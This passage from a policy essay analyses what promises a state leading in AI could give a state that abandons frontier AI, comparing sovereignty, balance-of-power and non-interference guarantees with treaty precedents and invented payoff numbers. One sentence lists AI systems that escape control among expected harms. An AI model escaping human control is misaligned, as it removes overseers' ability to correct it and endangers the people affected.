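Such a country would be better served by one of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas, weapons that disable themselves on entering a particular country's airspace. They think this limit would be easier to agree on and harder to fool than one that requires the weapon to determine whether its owner is striking first, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. The limit would protect the recipient's territory whether or not the recipient had nuclear weapons, but it would have to apply to a large part of the assurer's arsenal and would do nothing against malware.

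### Nuclear deterrents and offensive capabilities

Aarne and Petrie use the term "sovereignty guarantee" for a state's promise that its AI development will not threaten other states' sovereignty, even if the overall balance of power shifts. The promise is meant to remove other states' incentive to attack pre-emptively in self-defence, while letting the state that makes it keep most of the benefits of AI.

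In one version, a state promises not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. This protects nuclear powers and the allies they have undertaken to defend, which are said to be under their "nuclear umbrella". It doesn't protect non-nuclear states outside any alliance, because they have no deterrent to preserve. Some of the dangerous technologies are foreseeable, such as highly advanced missile defence, which an earlier treaty restricted. Aarne and Petrie say that checking for unforeseeable ones in the long term would mean monitoring a state's entire research ecosystem.

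The other version is a promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive capabilities that would threaten others. Aarne and Petrie say this would extend protection to non-nuclear states and give nuclear ones a second layer of deterrence. They acknowledge this is "the age-old idea of arms control", but think chips with built-in guarantees could make it easier to verify. For example, it might be possible to verify that a drone's AI was trained to refuse offensive missions. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report, partly because the line between offence and defence is unclear. For instance, an army that destroys missile launchers on enemy territory may say it is defending itself.

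Both versions go further than a non-use assurance, because they restrict what a state develops or deploys as well as what it does. This helps the recipient if the assurer's government changes, since the new government cannot immediately use a weapon against it that the old one never deployed. But neither version would stop the assurer from using AI advice to operate its existing ships and aircraft more effectively, and neither covers economic pressure. The word "threaten" also needs a definition, because almost any capable army threatens some neighbour.

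### The balance of power

Aarne and Petrie's broadest proposal is a guarantee that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among "some set of major states". Governments could cap the computing power, data or model size each state uses, or the abilities of its models. They could also share leading models, give one another a veto over new training runs, or move all frontier development into a joint project.

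A balance-of-power guarantee limits how far ahead a state can get but does not by itself forbid any hostile act. A major power that stayed within every cap could still cause blackouts in a small neighbour. Equality among the strongest states has never reliably protected weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

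The guarantee also fits badly with a bargain in which the recipient agrees to fall behind, except in the version that shares models. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a leading model runs on another state's chips and the supplier cannot take it back. The receiving state could use the model privately but could not copy it off the chips or remove its safeguards. This would protect the recipient from a sudden cut-off better than a promise would, but the technology is not ready, and the recipient would still need a commitment to share later models.

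A more recent proposal, "Plan A", published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would include more countries. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would make a verified deal to prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Frontier training centres would publish their research, and companies in several countries would be allowed to reach comparable capabilities.

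Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats third parties as "peripheral complications". He expects Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. These countries have leverage because they make chips or the machines that produce them. A country outside that supply chain would find it harder to get a guarantee written into the deal.

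### Leaving AI programmes alone

Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit formally not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and suggests that Washington make this official doctrine. He adds that the United States could use new AI capabilities with restraint, to avoid the impression that it will employ them "to subjugate others". Such restraint would be a pattern of conduct rather than a formal pledge, but it could be broader, because a country can be subjugated without being destroyed.

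Mazarr bases his argument on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, and years of delay before discoveries become factories and weapons. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose absolute hegemony. He sees more danger in a growing series of serious but separate harms, such as attacks on infrastructure by groups using AI, or AI systems that escape control. He accepts that a government might still act rashly if it believed a rival was about to gain a sudden advantage, and that the situation could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. He also thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the rest of his strategy consists of intelligence on rival programmes, continued investment in AI and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks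 and accidents.

The pledge not to pre-empt is worth little to a recipient, because it protects the kind of programme the recipient has given up. The assurer would probably want instead an explicit right to act against any secret frontier programme it found. The restraint on subjugating others is more relevant, but the assurer would decide for itself what that restraint required.

Some strategies that would reduce the risk of conflict include no promise to other states. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" to mean an American policy of fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. They argue that nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States secure, so a rival's lead in AI matters only if it is large enough to undermine that security. They also favour less punitive economic tools, because the United States depends on foreign chips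 and minerals. A small country might face fewer interventions and trade restrictions under such a policy, but the next president could reverse it. The policy would also loosen alliances, which could weaken the protection some non-nuclear states now have.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces. A recipient could copy the resilience measures but would struggle to counter the newest military AI with older models.

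### Non-interference

The broadest undertaking, noninterference, is also the closest to the bargain in which a state gives up frontier AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while "guaranteeing noninterference in their affairs". In return, they would accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner argues that without such a deal, rivals who saw they were losing might make a last attempt to sabotage the winner.

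Taken literally, non-interference would rule out nearly every hostile act, including the election meddling that China's AI initiative opposes. But Aschenbrenner does not define the term, and governments have long disagreed about where interference begins. An assurer could promise non-interference and still fund opposition newspapers, believing that this supports a free press, even though the recipient would consider it interference.

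The recipient would also have little leverage to insist on a definition, because Aschenbrenner would make the offer once it was clear that the United States would decisively win, when its rivals would have no option but to negotiate.

### Five cases for a small state

Suppose the recipient is a small country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, and the assurer does five things to it:

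- Blackout: AI agents cut off power to the capital for two days.
- Blockade: the navy closes the main port for six weeks, following a plan written by AI, to force a change in foreign policy.
- Election campaign: AI agents pose as thousands of the recipient's citizens to help one party win.
- Cut-off: the assurer stops all AI services until the recipient drops a trade agreement.
- Spying: AI agents copy and read the email of every ministry.

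In the table, "allowed" means only that the promise in question does not forbid the act. Other law may still forbid it, as the UN Charter forbids the blockade.

| Promise | Blackout | Blockade | Election campaign | Cut-off | Spying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to threaten the recipient's survival | Allowed | Allowed, unless it endangers the state itself | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Not to use AI to undermine its sovereignty | Forbidden | Forbidden, if planning counts as use | Probably forbidden | Disputed | Disputed |
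| Not to undermine nuclear deterrents | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive capabilities | Forbidden, if the agents count as such a capability | Probably allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |
| To preserve the balance of power | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden only if the guarantee includes sharing models | Allowed |
| Not to pre-empt AI progress | Allowed, unless aimed at AI data centres | Allowed, unless aimed at chip imports | Allowed | Allowed, unless aimed at AI development | Allowed |
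| Not to subjugate the recipient | Disputed | Probably forbidden | Disputed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Not to interfere in its affairs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Disputed |

The survival promise permits almost everything here, even a six-week blockade that could bankrupt exporters and leave hospitals without medicine. A nuclear power may accept this because it can respond to a blackout or a blockade itself and mainly needs reassurance that it will keep its deterrent. A small state has no comparable response, so it most needs a promise that covers harms below the survival threshold.

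Such a state may gain little even in the extreme case. A great power could often conquer a small neighbour without advanced AI, and the UN Charter already forbids such conquest. A promise not to exploit an *AI-enabled* advantage would not cover an invasion that ordinary tanks could carry out. If the parties include a survival clause, it should therefore forbid conquest by any means.

The promises about sovereignty and non-interference protect the recipient much better, but they leave important cases in dispute. Either could serve as a general statement of purpose, but the recipient would still need separate clauses on its power grid, elections and AI supply.

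### Whether rivals could believe such a promise

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject the whole approach. "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them," they write. They say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. A state with sole access to superintelligence might be able to dominate its rivals completely, and even undermine nuclear deterrence, so no government could rely on another's promise for its survival.

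Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten to sabotage any AI project they regard as an imminent danger, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They want states to make the threats more predictable by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing red lines and eventually setting up verification. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a standing threat to start a war over ambiguous intelligence would be very unstable.

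Patell and Guest argue that a promise can help prevent a war even if the rival does not trust the United States. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to trample anyone. The promise therefore only has to lower the rival's estimate of the danger, not remove all fear. Suppose a government would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled, and currently puts the chance at 25 percent. A promise that lowers its estimate to 15 percent prevents the war. The promise may not have to last forever, because the rival might expect to catch up. Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was convinced the United States was about to gain such an advantage and wanted to trample it.

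This is a good reply in the case of nuclear-armed rivals, but a weaker one for a state deciding whether to give up frontier AI. A small increase in confidence might stop a government from starting a disastrous war but not persuade it to close its most advanced laboratories. The recipient also does not expect to catch up, so the promise has to last as long as the recipient's restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja's objection is strongest where one state could gain total dominance. An assurer would gain far less from blacking out a small country's capital and would still have to deal with other governments afterwards. A promise not to cause such a blackout may therefore be easier to believe than a promise not to take over the world.

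Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival appears eager to test that threshold. A vague threshold works for a state that can decide for itself when to retaliate. A small state receiving an assurance would have to persuade other governments that the assurer had broken its promise, so it needs a definition they can apply.

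## How breadth changes what states will promise

A state that gives up frontier AI would ideally get a promise that covers every hostile act and is clear enough for other governments to recognise a breach. If such a promise requires the assurer to give up too much, the assurer will refuse to sign or sign without intending to comply.

### What breadth costs the assurer

Each act the definition covers is an option the assurer gives up. An assurer that promises not to disrupt the recipient's banks, for example, cannot knock out a payment system there that a terrorist group is using.

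A promise also weakens threats, including threats the assurer never meant to carry out. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that this could mean nuclear retaliation, although Bush had decided against it. Iraq was a member of the NPT, so the 1978 American assurance, on its face, protected it from nuclear attack. The hint could work only if Iraq did not fully trust that assurance. An assurer that promises never to interfere with the recipient's power grid similarly gives up the option of hinting that it might.

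An assurer that keeps its promise can still be accused of breaking it. Suppose the recipient finds unfamiliar code in its customs computers and blames the assurer. To clear itself, the assurer might have to show what its AI agents were doing that week, which would expose its operations against other countries, but staying silent would make it look guilty. A promise covering every intrusion could cause this problem every month, while a promise limited to blackouts would rarely cause it, because blackouts of whole cities are rare and public.

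### Why vague cover is worth less

Broad clauses tend to be vague, because it is hard to find precise words for everything from a forged video to a customs delay. A vague clause lets the assurer deny that it has broken its word, and the recipient gains little from a clause it doesn't believe. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China left room for such denials because it did not define the limits of national security.

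The assurer may even prefer vague wording. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that would fire only after an enemy attack, and note that each side would argue for firing conditions it privately knew how to fool. Similarly, an assurer might readily accept a ban on "interference" because it is confident it can call whatever it does something else. If a powerful state agrees to a sweeping clause without much argument, the recipient should be suspicious.

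Patell and Guest also offer a simple model of when a state keeps its word. State A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI and promises not to exploit it. State B does not know whether A is restrained, and would gain nothing by exploiting the advantage, or aggressive. B can start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides, or wait. If B waits, A gets its advantage and then chooses:

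- If A keeps the promise, its payoff is 0.
- If A breaks the promise, it pays a penalty *m*, such as a loss of reputation. An aggressive A also makes a gain *V*, so its payoff is *V − m*.

A restrained state has no reason to break the promise. An aggressive state keeps it only if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as the gain, *V*, so B can safely wait only under that condition.

In this model, B learns nothing about A's type from the promise. An aggressive state makes it too, because refusing would bring on a war and there is no penalty until the promise is broken. Patell and Guest find an exception if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, for instance because it fears that its rival will catch up. Otherwise, the promise works only because breaking it carries a penalty.

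The model leaves out vagueness. To add it, let *p* be the chance that other governments agree a breach has occurred. The expected penalty is then *p × m*, and an aggressive state keeps its promise only if that is at least *V*. Suppose the gain *V* is 6 and the penalty *m* is 10 (both numbers are invented). If everyone would recognise a breach, the state would lose 4 by committing one, so it keeps its promise. If the wording is so vague that there is only an even chance of agreement, the expected penalty falls to 5, and the state can expect to gain 1 by breaking its promise.

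Vagueness can also reduce the penalty a state will accept. Patell and Guest consider automatic punishments, such as a switch that cuts power to a state's own military data centres if it strikes first. They note that the larger the punishment, the more certain that state would want to be that an adversary could not trigger it falsely. A government might accept a severe penalty for bombing a port, but probably not for "undermining stability".

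If the penalty for breaking a promise is mainly lost reputation, a broad promise also deters less after the first violation, because a state can lose much of its reputation only once. Suppose the assurer promises to refrain from all hostile acts, and the recipient then catches it reading a minister's email. The assurer now has less to lose by attacking the power grid. Separate promises about spying and power grids would limit this loss of deterrence.

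### What leading and lagging states want

States also disagree about how broad the definition should be because they expect different futures. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state ahead in AI would much prefer guaranteeing other states' sovereignty to preserving the balance of power, because a sovereignty guarantee would let it keep most of its lead and avoid difficult negotiations about what balance is acceptable.

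A lagging state has reason to want the broader guarantee. If it accepted a ban on only the dangerous technologies that people can foresee today and let the leader continue, it would be far behind economically and technologically by the time an unforeseen danger appeared, and poorly placed to demand a new rule. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push for the broader guarantee early, using the military and economic leverage they still have.

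The same reasoning applies to a list of covered acts. The recipient should settle the list before it closes its frontier programme. A country that never had a serious programme has much less to offer in return and may have to accept a narrow promise.

### When hostility moves elsewhere

A narrow promise has a different weakness, because a state that still wants to pressure the recipient can use any means the promise doesn't cover. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They also limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but they didn't limit the number of cruisers, and they then competed in building those.

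The navies then competed in cruisers and built many of them up to the limit, so the maximum size became a standard one. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this competition. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, but Japan left the whole system at the end of 1936.

The new cruisers offset only part of the treaty's benefit. The treaty had stopped a race to build battleships, which cost far more than cruisers, and the navies would have built some cruisers anyway to protect trade and replace old ships.

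Domestic politics can also cause diversion. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, describe how leaders win votes for arms control treaties by increasing defence efforts in areas the treaties do not cover. In 2010, for example, while seeking the Senate's approval for the New START treaty, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The treaty limited deployed warheads and launchers but did not cover these facilities. A government that gave up AI-run attacks on power grids might have to promise its legislature more money for AI-run propaganda.

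The harm from diversion depends on whether an uncovered act can achieve the same goal as a covered one. An assurer that wants a trade concession might get it by blacking out the recipient's capital or by cutting off its AI services. But an assurer planning an invasion could not replace an attack on the recipient's radar with a trade restriction. For each act they leave out, drafters should therefore ask both how much harm it does by itself and whether the assurer could use it in place of a covered act.

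### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. "Armed attack" includes autonomous weapons, and spying and planning share a row. The value of a clause is what the recipient gains if the assurer keeps it, and the expected value is that gain multiplied by the chance that the assurer keeps it.

| Act covered | Value to recipient | Chance of being kept | Expected value | Cost to assurer |
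|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Armed attack | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 3 |
| Influence operations | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Economic coercion | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Intelligence and planning | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 9 |
| All five | | | 19.8 | 22 |

Suppose the assurer will accept a total burden of up to 8, and the recipient will give up frontier AI only for an expected value of at least 12. A promise covering all five acts is worth 19.8 to the recipient but places a burden of 22 on the assurer, so the assurer refuses. A promise covering only cyberattack and armed attack is worth 16 to the recipient and places a burden of 5 on the assurer, so both states would accept it.

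If the assurer reacts to this narrow promise with extra propaganda and trade pressure that reduce its value to the recipient by 5, the promise is worth only 11 and the recipient refuses.

Adding influence operations raises the expected value of the recipient's direct protection to 17.2 and the assurer's burden to 8, the most it will accept. If this also reduces the diverted harm from 5 to 3, the promise is worth 14.2 to the recipient and both states can sign. Even if the diverted harm stayed at 5, the promise would be worth 12.2, just enough for the recipient to sign. Adding economic coercion instead would give the recipient slightly more direct protection, but it would raise the assurer's burden to 10, which is above its limit.

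The agreement is fragile, because if the assurer lost 4 instead of 3 from the clause on influence operations, no combination of acts would satisfy both states.

In the example, the chance of keeping each clause is independent of the others, but in practice a government that breaks one clause may become less trustworthy on all of them. Suppose routine breaches of the spying clause reduced the assurer's chance of keeping the clauses on cyberattack and armed attack from 0.8 to 0.6. The promise covering all five acts would then be worth 15.8, slightly less than the 16 that those two clauses are worth alone before any diversion. Adding the other clauses would then have made the recipient less safe from the attacks it fears most.

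Averages are also a poor guide when one outcome is a disaster, because a country may not accept a one-in-five chance of invasion however much it gains elsewhere. The two limits, 8 and 12, could change too. The recipient might accept less protection in return for guaranteed access to the assurer's models, and the assurer might give up more in return for better inspections. No government could measure any of these quantities precisely, so the example cannot be used to predict which promise two real states would agree on.

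### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer members

Political scientists have studied the related question of whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to cooperate a great deal and "broad" if many states join. In their terms, a promise that covers more hostile acts is deeper, not broader.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for a rational case for starting with a small group of states and expanding it over time. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries, ranked from strictest to loosest by how much pollution each wants to allow. If all eleven join and vote on one common limit, they adopt the one the sixth country prefers, because five countries want a stricter limit and five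 a looser one. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the third country's preferred limit, which is much stricter.

Gilligan objects that this result depends on every member accepting the same limit. Some agreements set different limits for different countries, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over a separate limit for each member, and the trade-off disappears. The members then gain nothing by leaving out a reluctant country, and they lose whatever it would have contributed.

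AI non-use assurances can vary in the same way, because each assurer makes its own promise to the recipient. One might promise not to use AI against the recipient's power grid or elections, and another might promise this only for the power grid. The recipient would not have to limit every promise to what the most reluctant assurer will accept, though that assurer may be the one it fears most.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested for a trade-off between depth and participation in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text had certain features and how many states had ratified it by 2006, controlling for its subject and how long it had been open. The table gives the difference in ratifications associated with each feature.

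| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No statistically significant difference |
| Enforcement | No statistically significant difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

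They explain the effect of specific targets by saying that such targets show how much a government has to change and leave it less room to respond to surprises. A government that misses a specific target also does more damage to its reputation, which is what the recipient of an AI promise would want.

The results on monitoring and enforcement are weaker evidence than they look. Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had such provisions, not whether they were effective, and they acknowledge that most may be largely nominal. Governments may not object to provisions that have little effect.

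Research on weapons treaties found a different effect of precision. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how long states took to join such treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join if the treaty had a high degree of obligation or if they were involved in rivalries. They were faster to join treaties that were precise or that delegated more authority to others, such as an international body.

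The difference may arise because a precise environmental target specifies only how much a government must pay, while a precise weapons treaty also specifies which weapons it may keep. AMC Insights (2026) examined arms control agreements that states had signed but not ratified. It found no statistically significant difference based on the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute mechanisms, or whether the agreement was bilateral.

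All three studies cover only agreements that governments concluded, so a draft too demanding for anyone to sign, like the promise covering all five acts in the worked example, would never appear in their data. They also count or time ratifications by many states, whereas an AI non-use assurance depends on the few states that have frontier AI. Even so, the studies give the recipient no good reason to accept vague wording in the hope of attracting more assurers. The evidence on whether precision deters states is mixed, and a vague clause is easier to break without penalty.

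### The pledge against anti-satellite missile tests

A recent promise about space shows what a very narrow commitment can achieve. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. The test created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter. Five months later the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight to their target.

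The pledge is narrow because anti-satellite technology is hard to separate from peaceful or defensive technology. In 2008 the United States destroyed a failing satellite with an interceptor designed to stop ballistic missiles. A ban on every missile that could hit a satellite would have restricted missile defence. The pledge instead covers an act that leaves visible evidence, because many countries can track the debris with radar.

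By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the same pledge, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and every member of the EU. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with anti-satellite missiles, and of the four, only the United States has made the pledge.

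Russia and China objected that the pledge not to test missiles against satellites let states keep developing the missiles and use them in war. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States had rejected partly because it did not cover ground-based missiles. Each side wanted to begin with the activity it could most easily give up. The United States had already shown that it could hit a satellite, so it gave up little by stopping the tests.

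No destructive anti-satellite test has been publicly recorded in the three years after the American pledge of 2022. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because there had been only four such tests since 2007, and a three-year gap could easily have occurred by chance. The United States has continued to field equipment that jams satellite signals, which the pledge does not cover. It was already doing so before the pledge, so this doesn't show that the pledge pushed it toward jamming.

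The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much an AI non-use assurance protects its recipient. If thirty countries without frontier AI promised not to use it against a state, that state would be hardly any safer.

### A firm core with softer outer commitments

States could ease the trade-off by making some parts of the promise more binding than others. The core would forbid grave attacks and the disruption of essential services, with agreed penalties for violations. For influence operations and economic pressure, the state making the promise might only have to explain itself when asked and consider the recipient's objections. The Budapest Memorandum, by contrast, offered only consultation for all its commitments.

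Soft commitments can be worth having even if the assurer often ignores them. In the worked example, suppose that soft clauses on influence and economic coercion cost the assurer 1 and 2, and that it has only a 0.2 chance of keeping each. Together with the two core clauses, they cost 8 and have an expected value of 17.8. Replacing the two soft clauses with a firm clause on influence costs the same and gives 17.2. The difference is small and the numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how two soft commitments might be worth as much as one firm one.

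The core and the soft commitments should be in separate documents. Otherwise, the assurer's frequent disregard for the soft commitments could make a breach of the core seem normal. The recipient's leaders would also have to resist telling voters that the soft commitments protect them as much as the core does.

### Widening the promise in steps

States can also start with a narrow promise and add acts to it later. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer grew this way, from eight chemicals in 1987 to nearly a hundred now. Governments could keep adding chemicals partly because industry found affordable substitutes.

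A promise to limit the use of AI would probably become harder to widen over time. Each year, the promising state's agencies would rely more on AI and so lose more by giving up another use, while the recipient would have less left to offer in return. A vague commitment to discuss new clauses in five years would therefore be worth very little to the recipient.

The parties could deal with this by agreeing on all the steps at the start and matching each one to a step the recipient takes. For example, the recipient might stop new training runs when the core takes effect, but give up its most advanced chips only when the clause on influence operations takes effect. If the assurer delayed that clause, the recipient would still have the chips.

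The parties would also need a trigger for each step. Finke considers the reverse problem of when states should relax a limit on AI development, and finds that accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the parties are ready. The parties could instead wait until investigators can reliably identify the work of AI agents. That condition fits the purpose better, but they could argue for years about whether it had been met. Finke also warns that interested groups will work to satisfy or block a condition regardless of its purpose. Since the assurer would benefit from delay, a date is safer for the recipient.

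Adding more assurers could slow the addition of new clauses. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a working paper on world trade rules, notes that a trade-off between depth and membership can emerge over time even if there was none at the start. If every assurer had to approve each new clause, any one of them could block it, so the parties should settle the schedule before others join.

An assurer could also be more willing to accept a broad promise if it had a right to withdraw. Finke expects states to want a plausible way out of AI agreements because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice for leaving a limit on AI development. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up.

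Four months' notice would be far too short for a recipient that has lost its engineers and chips. The assurer could instead be free to leave the outer commitments at short notice but have to give several years' notice before leaving the core commitments.

### Consulting over doubtful cases

Some acts will be hard to classify, however carefully the parties draft their definition. The United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission for such cases under their 1972 treaty on missile defences. In the 1970s American officials asked about new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. The Soviets said the silos were launch-control posts, and the Americans eventually accepted this. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos from satellites, and the United States changed the shelters.

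The commission was much less useful when one side was determined to deny a breach. In 1983 American intelligence identified a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited early-warning radars. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit until 1989 that it violated the treaty.

A similar body for AI could publish its decisions as examples, so that the parties would not argue for decades about what the words meant, as ENMOD's members did about its threshold. Each published decision would make it easier for other governments to recognise the next breach, which would raise the expected penalty for committing one. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with dispute procedures attract more members, which gives some hope that assurers would accept such a body.

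The main difficulty is evidence, because the recipient cannot observe an AI agent's instructions the way American satellites could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The body could presume that an intrusion into protected systems is hostile unless the assurer explains it within thirty days. The assurer would not agree to this presumption for every kind of intrusion, because doing so would expose too many of its intelligence operations. It might accept the presumption for the core, where it should rarely need to explain anything.
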